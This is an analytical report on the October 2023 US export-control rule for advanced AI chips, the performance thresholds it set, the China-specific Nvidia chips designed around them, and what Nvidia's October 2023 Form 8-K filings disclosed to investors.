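# The October 2023 US chip export rule and Nvidia's filings on its China sales

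## Export licenses, Nvidia's China chips and company filings before October 2023

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, released a rule that required a license to export two Nvidia chips, the A800 and the H800, to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had made both for Chinese customers after BIS restricted its best products in October 2022. Nvidia told investors about the new rule the same day and reported its sales in China over the following quarters.

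### What the chips do

The A800 and H800 are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training an AI model consists mostly of such arithmetic. Data center GPUs also have a large memory and fast links for exchanging data with other GPUs.

The links matter because no single chip can hold a large model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes. A chip of this class has about 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would take nine chips, and training needs more memory for working data. The rest of the 2,048 chips are there to finish training in a reasonable time. According to the paper,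 the largest companies run clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

Each chip in such a cluster works on its share of the problem, sends its results to other chips, and often needs theirs before it can go on. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle. A calculation by Zhao and colleagues gives a sense of scale. In every layer of DeepSeek's model, each token (a word or piece of a word) goes to nine sub-networks that sit on different chips. A token is about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. For 32 tokens at a time, over network links that carry 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes

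(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 billion ≈ 121 microseconds.

At 900 gigabytes per second, each transfer between chips takes under 7 microseconds. Over the model's 61 layers, the faster connection raises the theoretical limit from 67 tokens per second to about 1,200. These figures are for running a finished model, but training also involves constant traffic between chips. Engineers can hide part of the delay, though not always all of it, by letting a chip compute on one batch of data while it sends another.

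Two obvious measures for a regulator who wants to limit AI training are how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

### Licenses and interim final rules

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives technical limits for each entry and the destinations for which an exporter needs a license. A license requirement means the exporter must legally get permission before exporting. It becomes a ban only if BIS refuses, so its effect depends heavily on how BIS reviews applications.

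The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. It required a license to send either to China and set a "presumption of denial" for most applications. This meant the Bureau (BIS) would refuse a license unless the applicant gave it a reason not to, so companies could hardly plan their sales around approval. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told companies that BIS would weigh the goods' non-commercial uses, the risk of diversion to the military, and whether foreign suppliers offered the same thing.

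BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, by sending it what the trade calls an "is informed" letter. A questioner asked Kendler about letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD a few weeks before the October 2022 rule, noting that computer manufacturers who build the same chips into their machines had received none. Kendler would not comment on specific letters and said only that the requirement in the new rule now governed.

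The October 2022 rule was an "interim final" rule, meaning it became binding before the agency had collected and answered public comments. Agencies usually propose a rule and respond to comments before issuing a binding version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on October 7, 2022, the chip entries took effect on October 21, and the original deadline for comments was December 12. Companies had to comply for about a year before BIS published its responses to 43 comments on 78 topics in the October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Several commenters objected to having to comply first, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The October 2023 rule was also interim final, with a general effective date of November 17 and comments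 due a month later.

### The October 2022 test and the chips that fell outside it

The 2022 version of entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it reached two limits together:

- bit length × trillions of operations per second of 4,800 or more, and
- a transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 both come to 4,800. The highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure counts, but BIS excluded the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. The transfer rate is the total in both directions over all of a chip's connections, except those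 to ordinary working memory.

The A100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip before the H100, could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to server maker Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU*. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, about 4 percent over the performance limit. The chip's links ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit for transfer speed.

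Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 312 trillion operations for the A800 as for the A100, and gives link speed as the only difference between them, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. NVIDIA (2023) also gives 400, counting both directions, in its datasheet for a version of the A800 with less memory. Because the rule counts all connections, one should arguably add the 64 gigabytes per second of the slot that joins the chip to its server, but the total of 464 is still well below 600. The A800 therefore exceeded the processing limit but stayed below the link-speed threshold, so 3A090 did not cover it. It fell under 3A991, a less strict entry that on its own required a license for destinations such as Iran and North Korea but not for China. Separate controls on supercomputers and on named Chinese organizations still applied.

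The H800 followed from the same idea. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it had made a version of its newest chip, the H100, for the Chinese market, and that the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. Nvidia would not say what it had changed. Nellis and Lee's Reuters report, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, cites an industry source in China who put the H800's transfer rate at about half that of the H100. Zhao and colleagues give the exact figures as 400 gigabytes per second for the H800 and 900 for the H100. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for training AI models.

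### The "loophole" dispute

An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that no one could program it to exceed the limit (Lee, 2022, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). The second claim mattered legally because the 2022 entry covered chips that are "programmable to have" the controlled transfer rate as well as chips that have it. A limit that customers could undo in software would not have kept the chip outside the entry.

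Nvidia also moved fast. The spokesperson said the A800 went into production in "Q3", and Nvidia's fiscal third quarter ended on October 30, 2022, about three weeks after BIS released the rule. Design work presumably began earlier, perhaps when the government's letter arrived in August. Nvidia declined to tell Lee whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. The commercial reason was clear, since the company had warned in August that about $400 million of quarterly sales to China was at risk.

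Others saw a chip built to get around the rule. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100", though Lam also thought the redesign made ample business sense. When the October 2023 rule came out, Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, called the gap a "loophole" that the Biden administration was now closing. BIS wrote in the 2023 rule that some chips below the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. (BIS also mentioned "technical workarounds" there, but it was referring to the separate problem of buyers using a larger number of small chips to equal one restricted chip.) BIS dropped the limit that Nvidia had designed around, and the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that transfer speed is no longer among the criteria.

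The slower links were certainly a disadvantage for Chinese buyers. Lam called them a clear downgrade for a data center that uses thousands of chips together, and Nellis and Lee pointed out that slower transfer means longer training. But DeepSeek's experience supports BIS's view. Zhao and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance from a model trained on H800s, which they achieved by designing the model around the hardware's limits. Their result comes from one cluster of 2,048 chips at a company unusually good at this kind of engineering, and it does not show how the slower links would perform in a cluster fifty times the size. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the 2022 rule kept capable training hardware out of China.

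Nvidia has a strong case that it did nothing wrong. BIS chose to restrict only chips that reached both limits, and Kendler told industry plainly that this meant chips that were very fast and could also send data very quickly to other chips. Kendler described the measures as deliberately narrow, to spare ordinary trade. BIS also asked for comments on whether a broader or different scope was warranted for these chips, so it knew that it might have drawn the line in the wrong place. "Loophole" seems a fair word for the test, but it is a much weaker accusation against a company that read the test and designed its chips to stay within the rules. Still, a company that designs chips so close to a limit takes the risk that the government will move it.

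### Form 8-K, regular reports and Nvidia's fiscal calendar

US public companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes them public. Companies use Form 8-K to report significant events between regular reports. According to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, the form has numbered items for particular events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, and companies must make most of these disclosures within four business days.

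Form 8-K has no specific item for new export rules. Companies can use Item 8.01, "Other Events", for anything they consider important that the form does not specifically require elsewhere. *What's the Deal?* (2022), a freewritings.law guide for lawyers, likewise separates the events a company must report from those it may report voluntarily. An Item 8.01 filing may leave out facts such as units shipped or orders on hand, because the form does not prescribe them and the company largely decides how much detail to give. US law still forbids companies from making materially false statements or omitting material facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading.

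An 8-K about a new rule will often contain forward-looking statements, which describe what the company expects to happen. Hetzner quotes one example, Nvidia's forecast on October 17, 2023 that the rule would have no meaningful near-term effect on its results. US securities law gives such statements some protection from investors' lawsuits if the company includes proper warnings about what could turn out differently. A forecast is good evidence of what management was prepared to tell investors that day, but not of sales that have yet to take place.

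Public companies file Form 10-Q after each of the first three fiscal quarters and Form 10-K after the full year. Both forms contain financial statements, a list of risks, and management's account of the results. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify both forms, and an independent accountant audits the annual statements. The SEC sets the topics and its staff reviews filings, but the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy, as its investor office stresses in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*.

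Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2024 ran from January 30, 2023 to January 28, 2024. Its third quarter ended on October 29, 2023, twelve days after BIS released the new rule, so most of the sales reported for that quarter came before the release. The rule's general effective date, November 17, fell in the fourth quarter.

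## The October 2023 thresholds and the chips redesigned to meet them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to restrict nearly comparable chips that fell just outside its October 2022 test and to prevent the use of many small chips in place of one restricted chip. BIS also cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. The October 2023 rule therefore changed both the definition of a restricted chip and the list of places and companies that need a license to receive one.

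### Total processing performance and performance density

Companies had complained that the 2022 test relied on "operations" per second without defining an operation. BIS worked with a technical advisory committee on a replacement, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The formula usually gives the same number as the old test, the non-sparse speed on a datasheet times the bit length. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest.

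The second measure, performance density, is new. It is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only silicon with modern "non-planar" transistors counts towards the area, but the whole die counts for every chip discussed below.

The revised entry 3A090 has two parts, each with two alternative tests. Part 3A090.a, for the most powerful chips, covers a chip with either

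- a.1: TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a.2: TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Part 3A090.b, for chips that a sufficiently well-funded buyer could still use to train large AI systems, covers a chip with either

- b.1: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or
- b.2: TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92.

The density limits are meant to stop manufacturers from getting around the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into several small ones. Suppose Nvidia cut an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, into four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and the four together could do as much arithmetic as the original. But each would have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be about 19, over three times the limit in a.2. To get below the density limits, a manufacturer has to use a lot of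 silicon for relatively little performance, which is expensive.

This protection does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance would have a TPP of 1,583 and need no license under 3A090 at any density. The buyer would have to connect and house ten of these chips to match one H100, and BIS presumably thought that was enough of a deterrent.

The revised 3A090 has no limit on transfer speed, although BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the old limit. A transfer-speed test remains only in 3A991, at 150 gigabytes per second. Chipmakers could therefore no longer take a fast chip out of 3A090 by slowing its links, but a chip below the new limits could have links of any speed without falling under 3A090.

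### Gaming chips and License Exception NAC

Without an exclusion, the new tests would have covered a good deal of gaming hardware. In its technical paper on the "Ada" generation of chips, NVIDIA rates the RTX 4080 gaming card at 389.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a die of 378.6 square millimetres. That gives a TPP of about 3,119 and a density of 8.2, which would meet test a.2. BIS excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, because it wanted to avoid restricting more and more ordinary products as they got faster.

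BIS created License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) for gaming chips at or above 4,800 and for data-center chips in 3A090.b. An exporter who wants to use it for China must first notify BIS. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the national security risk. If they don't object, the exporter gets a confirmation number and can ship without a license. If they object, the exporter would need to apply for a license, which BIS will probably refuse.

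The exception requires a written purchase order unless the shipment is a commercial sample. One notification covers repeated shipments under the same order. Exporters cannot use the exception for military buyers, military uses, or data-center chips in 3A090.a.

This makes 3A090.b considerably less strict than 3A090.a, at least on paper. The difference in practice depends on how often the agencies object, and the rule gives no standard for objections. So much also depends on marketing, which is a bit awkward. Two products can use the same die and have similar performance, but one needs a license and the other doesn't because its maker sells it for games, even though nothing physically prevents a buyer from putting a gaming card in a server. BIS seems to have recognized the problem, since it asked for comments on how to define the exclusion more precisely.

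### Countries and parent companies

The 2022 chip controls applied to China and Macau. The 2023 rule extended the license requirement to countries in three BIS country groups: D:1, for national security concerns; D:4, for missile proliferation; and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Countries also in group A:5 or A:6, which BIS treats more favorably, are exempt.

BIS reviews license applications for China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries with a presumption of denial. For the rest of the newly covered countries it presumes approval, so buyers there mainly face paperwork and delay. BIS added the extra countries because it feared that chips sold there would end up in China.

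The presumption of approval does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. License applications for a Chinese cloud company's data center face a presumption of denial wherever the data center is. Even in countries where the chips normally need no license, an exporter needs one if it knows the shipment is for such a company. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from placing servers abroad and training their models there.

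A Chinese company can also rent computing time in a data center that someone else owns, in which case nobody exports a chip to it. BIS left open whether to regulate this, and asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further rules, including requirements that providers check who their customers are.

### The chips Nvidia was already selling

The A800 and H800 perform AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, so both need a license under the new tests. The A800's TPP is 4,992, the same as under the old formula.

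The H800's TPP is 15,832 based on the H100's speed, more than three times the limit in a.1. Supermicro's *NVIDIA L40S Systems* lists 3,958 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100 NVL, which consists of two H100s. That figure includes sparsity, which doubles the speed. Halving it once for sparsity and once for the second chip leaves 989.5 trillion, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives the TPP.

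Nvidia's datasheet lists the L40S at 733 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, for a TPP of 5,864. (The 16-bit speed gives 5,793, but the higher figure counts.) The L40S connects to other chips only through the ordinary server slot, at 64 gigabytes per second, which is about a tenth of the 2022 limit on transfer speed. The old 3A090 therefore did not cover it, even though the chip had a higher TPP than the A100, and Nvidia did not need to make a special version for China.

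The L40 has the same 18,176 general-purpose cores as the L40S, but NVIDIA rates its 8-bit speed at only 362 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,896. Dividing by the die's 608.5 square millimetres gives a density of 4.76, which puts the L40 in 3A090.b and makes it eligible for License Exception NAC.

The RTX 4090, a gaming card with the same type of die, reaches 660.6 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 5,285. It is too fast for the gaming exclusion but is eligible for the exception because Nvidia sells it for gaming.

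### The chips Nvidia designed next

On November 9, 2023, about three weeks after BIS released the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had three new data-center chips for China: the H20, L20 and L2. Nvidia already had samples and planned mass production within a month. *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* (Tom's Hardware) counts them as Nvidia's second round of compliant chips, after the A800 and H800.

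The H20 uses the H100's die, which measures 814 square millimetres. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second, which it describes as a 16-bit speed with sparsity. Without sparsity that would be 148 trillion at 16 bits, or 296 trillion at 8 bits, since these chips work twice as fast on numbers half as long. The result is the same:

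TPP = 148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

This matches the density of 2.9 that Wccftech reports. It is also consistent with Wccftech's statement that the H100 is 6.68 times as fast, because 15,832 divided by 2,368 is 6.69.

The H20's TPP is well below the 4,800 needed for a.1. It has enough TPP for a.2, but only about half the required density. Its density is within the range for b.1, but its TPP is 32 short of the required 2,400. It has enough TPP for b.2, but its density is below the required 3.2. The H20 therefore meets none of the tests, so under the rule's thresholds Nvidia could sell it to China without a license or a notification.

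A single-die chip much faster than the H20 would be hard to make without falling under 3A090. A data-center chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 avoids 3A090 only if its performance density is below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. That is almost twice the area of the H100's die, already one of the largest in production. The practical limit is therefore a TPP just under 2,400, on a die of more than 750 square millimetres. The H20's TPP is within 1.4 percent of that limit.

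Nvidia got similarly close with the smaller dies. The L20 uses the AD102 die, the one in the L40, and a chip of that size must keep its TPP under about 1,947 to stay below a density of 3.2. Specifications that circulated in November 2023 list the L20 at 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 1,912. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* identifies the die correctly but wrongly says Nvidia adjusted the chip to the 4,800 limit. With a TPP just under 4,800, a chip of that size would have a density of almost 7.9 and need a license.

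The L2's die, at about 295 square millimetres, is too small to give it a low performance density at any useful speed. The chip therefore avoids the thresholds only if its total processing performance is below 1,600. Its reported 193 trillion operations per second give a figure of 1,544.

For gamers, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, which has 14,592 cores instead of the RTX 4090's 16,384. At the same clock speed, that reduces the TPP from 5,285 to about 4,707, just low enough for the gaming exclusion. Nvidia could have kept selling the original through License Exception NAC if the agencies had raised no objection. Making a slower version suggests it did not want to rely on the exception.

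| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Status for China under the October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License: a.1 and a.2 |
| H800 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | License: a.1 and a.2 |
| L40S | 733 × 8 | 5,864 | 608.5 | 9.6 | License: a.1 and a.2 |
| L40 | 362 × 8 | 2,896 | 608.5 | 4.8 | b.1 and b.2; eligible for NAC |
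| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | a.1 and a.2; eligible for NAC as a gaming chip |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Meets no test |
| L20 | 239 × 8 | 1,912 | 608.5 | 3.1 | Meets no test |
| L2 | 193 × 8 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Meets no test |
| RTX 4090D | about 588 × 8 | about 4,707 | 608.5 | 7.7 | Meets a.2, but excluded as a gaming chip |

Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line", and all four new products are indeed within 4 percent of the highest TPP the rule allows for their die size and market. But Nvidia gave up a lot of performance to comply, as the H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 and delivers 15 percent of its TPP.

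### Memory bandwidth

The best-known criticism of the formula is that it measures arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its own memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads 4 terabytes per second, according to Wccftech. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes per second. Patel and colleagues reported that one of the new chips, identified in their headline as the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running large language models.

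The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity but can generate text faster for a single user, because a language model writes one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the H20's memory speed of 4 terabytes per second lets it read the parameters about 57 times a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 manages about 48. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token, and the H20 could do that more than 2,000 times a second. Most of its arithmetic capacity is idle, so having less than the H100 doesn't slow it down here.

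The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. By the same rough calculation, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. This leaves out the memory that each conversation needs, which favors the H20. The H100 is also much better at processing a long prompt, since a chip can work on many of the prompt's tokens at once. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 for an important kind of work, but not in general.

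Guru3D lists the H20's link speed as 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice that of the A800 and H800, both of which now needed a license. Anyone who thought the old limit on link speed was useful can fairly object to this.

One defense of the thresholds is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote them to limit training. BIS described them as a way to ensure that chips for AI training are controlled. Training depends much more on arithmetic, because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so memory is less often the bottleneck. As a limit on training, the thresholds worked, since a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and would have to power and connect them all.

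The H20 is a poor substitute for an H100 in conventional training, and the critics' point is about a different use. But BIS also objected to China's deployment of advanced models, and its examples included military planning and decision-making, which involve running a trained model. Training has also changed since 2023. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so much of the computing goes into generating text, which the H20 does well. The case for leaving out memory bandwidth was reasonable in 2023 but has become weaker.

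### The thresholds in 2026

The US government later accepted part of this criticism. In April 2025 it notified Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a license, using memory bandwidth and link speed as criteria. It did not change the thresholds in 3A090.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, then added memory bandwidth to the published licensing regulations. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, as an example.

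The conditions require that the chip already be commercially available in the United States and that exports not delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen its own customers for unauthorized remote use.

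A Chinese company's data centers outside China still face the presumption of denial, so it could have a better chance of getting an H200 for a data center in Shanghai than for one in a country friendly to the United States.

The January 2026 rule left the October 2023 thresholds in place, and they probably still apply in late 2026. They determine whether a chip needs a license under 3A090, while newer, much higher limits determine how BIS reviews applications for China. An H200 is far above the 4,800 threshold, so it still needs a license, but BIS no longer presumes it should refuse one.

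## What Nvidia's event filings disclosed

Nvidia told investors about the October 2023 rule in two 8-Ks. It filed the first on October 17, the day BIS released the rule, and the second on October 24, after the government had told the company that part of the rule already applied to it. It filed both under Item 8.01, "Other Events".

### The filing of October 17, 2023

In the first filing, Nvidia (2023) named seven products that the rule covered: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The A100 and H100 had needed a license for China since 2022, so for them the rule mainly extended the requirement to more countries. The other five were newly covered. Nvidia said the list was incomplete, and its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, from November, adds an eighth product, a small data-center chip called the L4.

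The requirement also covered any system containing one of these chips. Nvidia's examples were DGX, its own line of complete AI servers, and HGX, the boards of linked GPUs that other manufacturers build into their servers. Future chips, boards and systems above the thresholds would also need a license. Nvidia's data-center chips usually get faster with each generation, so investors could infer that the rule would cover the H100's successors.

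Nvidia listed the destinations as China and country groups D1, D4 and D5, and gave Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples. It noted that Israel was not affected. BIS also places Israel in group A:6, which exempts it. Nvidia would also need a license to sell to a company elsewhere if that company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D5 country. That part of the rule is still in effect, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS has since issued guidance confirming it.

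The 8-K does not describe how BIS would review license applications. BIS presumed approval for most buyers in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam and denial for buyers in China. Someone who read only the 8-K might have thought Nvidia's business in the Gulf was as much at risk as its business in China.

Nvidia then said the requirement might delay product development, make it harder to support customers who already used the covered chips, interfere with supplies to customers outside the affected countries, and force the company to move some operations. Development could be delayed because export controls also apply when a company ships goods to its own staff, as when Nvidia sends an unreleased chip to its engineers in China for testing. The problem had already come up in 2022, when the government gave Nvidia a year to finish its work in China on the H100, according to a news article on the site of CSET,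 a research center at Georgetown University. Customers in unaffected countries could suffer because their orders might pass through an affected one. Nvidia had been filling some orders through a facility in Hong Kong.

Nvidia wrote that it might apply for licenses on behalf of customers but had no assurance that the government would grant any or respond in time. If anything, this understated the risk, because license applications for China faced a presumption of denial.

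Nvidia ended by saying that, given the "strength of demand for our products worldwide", it did not expect the restrictions to have a meaningful near-term impact on its financial results. In 2023 customers wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could supply, so if a Chinese company could not take delivery, Nvidia could supply another customer instead and its total revenue would hardly change.

The forecast covered Nvidia's total results, so it was compatible with a collapse in sales to China. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief financial officer Colette Kress said on the November call that she expected sales to the affected countries to fall significantly and growth elsewhere to more than offset the decline. Nvidia did not define "near-term" or "meaningful", and it made no forecast for the longer term. It had been more open about the longer term in the summer,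 when it warned in a filing that it might be "effectively excluded from all or part of the China market" (Fox Business, *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*).

Like most such forecasts, this one came with a list of things that could make it wrong, including competition, product defects and the world economy. Nvidia also referred readers to the risks in its regular reports, but the list itself did not include further changes to export controls, one of which came six days later.

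### The filing of October 24, 2023

The government contacted Nvidia on Monday, October 23. The SEC accepted Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) at 9:00 the next morning, half an hour before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's index page for the filing.

Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* quotes the main passage. The license requirement was now in force for products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. It had expected to have until mid-November. The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave the date as November 16, but the published rule, which governs, gave November 17. The notice therefore brought the requirement into force 25 days early.

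The L40 and the RTX 4090 are on the first list but not the second. Both kept the November date, although Tom's Hardware thought it unclear whether the early date applied to them. The notice set two conditions for the early date, and each product fails one. The L40's TPP is too low, and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card.

The government seems to have applied the early date only to the fastest data-center chips. Eligibility for License Exception NAC may partly explain why both products were left out, since it would have been odd to stop them at once and then offer a way to ship them to China a few weeks later. But the L4 was not subject to the early date either, and it cannot use the exception. Its TPP is only about 1,940, but its die is so small that its performance density puts it in 3A090.a, where data-center chips are ineligible.

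Nvidia repeated its forecast almost word for word. It did not expect the "accelerated timing" to have a meaningful near-term effect either.

### How BIS can bind one company

Strictly speaking, the rule's effective date never moved. BIS imposed the same requirement on Nvidia early, by telling the company about it.

Several provisions of the export regulations allow this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* sets out one of them, section 744.23(b). Under it, BIS may notify a company that it needs a license for a specific export if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in certain uses, such as a supercomputer in China. The notice must be given by, or at the direction of, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. It can be oral, but a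 written version must follow within two working days.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each of these "is informed" letters states which items or activities need a license, how BIS will review applications, and how to apply. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as one that breaks a published rule.

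Nvidia did not name the legal basis for the October 23 notice. For the company's August 2022 letter, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) pointed to section 744.21, which concerns military users and military uses in China, Russia and a few other countries, and said that BIS rarely sent such letters. A year later, Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted a lawyer named Fischer, who saw "more and more" of them and thought BIS was using them to get ahead of its own rules on emerging technologies. Nvidia had also reported a new requirement that summer for some customers in the Middle East.

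A notice binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally fast chip and no notice could legally have kept shipping to China until November 17. Tom's Hardware wrote that the government had sped up the restrictions for "Nvidia and other companies", but Nvidia reported only its own notice, which is not evidence that AMD or Intel received one.

### Why the date moved

Nvidia gave no reason for the change, as Fox Business noted, and a BIS spokesperson declined to comment to Export Compliance Daily (*Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). The government most likely made the change to stop Chinese companies from stocking up before the deadline. This is an inference from BIS's general views about delay and a newspaper report about Nvidia's shipments.

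The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already argued in the rule that long delays allow stockpiling. It set a 30-day delay, except where "a sooner effective date is warranted". BIS did not apply that exception to the fastest AI chips when it released the rule on October 17, so it presumably considered 30 days an acceptable risk then, but it had changed its view by October 23.

The Wall Street Journal published the newspaper report on October 31, and World Trade Scanner reproduces it as *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Nvidia had finished its 2023 deliveries of advanced AI chips to China and stopped taking new orders from there. It was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the rule took effect, but the government's letter made that impossible.

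BIS feared stockpiling, Nvidia was helping its customers stockpile, and the government cut the 30-day window short for the chips a Chinese AI company would most want to store. These facts fit together well, but the Journal did not report that officials knew about the early shipments or acted because of them. Officials may have heard about purchases through other channels, or they may have just reconsidered, since anyone could have predicted that buyers would use the window to buy. I would give more weight to the general concern about stockpiling than to the early shipments as the reason for the change.

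Nvidia could legally ship the H800 to most Chinese customers until October 23, so speeding up deliveries before then broke no rule. Companies often bring deliveries forward before a new restriction takes effect.

The Journal also reported that major Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024, a figure that came from one unnamed person. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had all placed large orders. The figure is at least plausible, since it is a little under a quarter of the $22 billion in revenue from Nvidia's data-center business over the previous four quarters.

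The rule would have stopped most of the $5 billion in orders even without the letter, because they were for delivery in 2024. The letter's earlier date cost Nvidia only the sales it could have delivered in the 25 days before November 17. Spread evenly over a year, $5 billion comes to about $340 million in 25 days. Nvidia was trying to deliver faster than that, but it probably could not have gone much faster, because the chips take a long time to make and, according to the Journal, it had not given priority to producing A800s and H800s in 2023.

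An Nvidia spokesperson told the Journal that the company was allocating its AI systems to customers in the United States and elsewhere and looking for additional supply. The spokesperson repeated that the controls would have no meaningful impact in the near term, but did not address the $5 billion or the early deliveries. Nvidia gave Lim much the same answer for *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (2023).

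### Dollar figures in 2022 and 2025

Nvidia included a dollar figure when it reported direct notices from the government in August 2022 and April 2025, but not in either October 2023 filing.

| Date of notice or rule | Nvidia's filing | Products named | Dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2022 | August 31, 2022 | A100, H100 | About $400 million of sales at risk |
| October 17, 2023 | October 17, 2023 | A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S, RTX 4090 | None |
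| October 23, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | A100, A800, H100, H800, L40S | None |
| April 9, 2025 | April 15, 2025 | H20 | Up to about $5.5 billion of charges |

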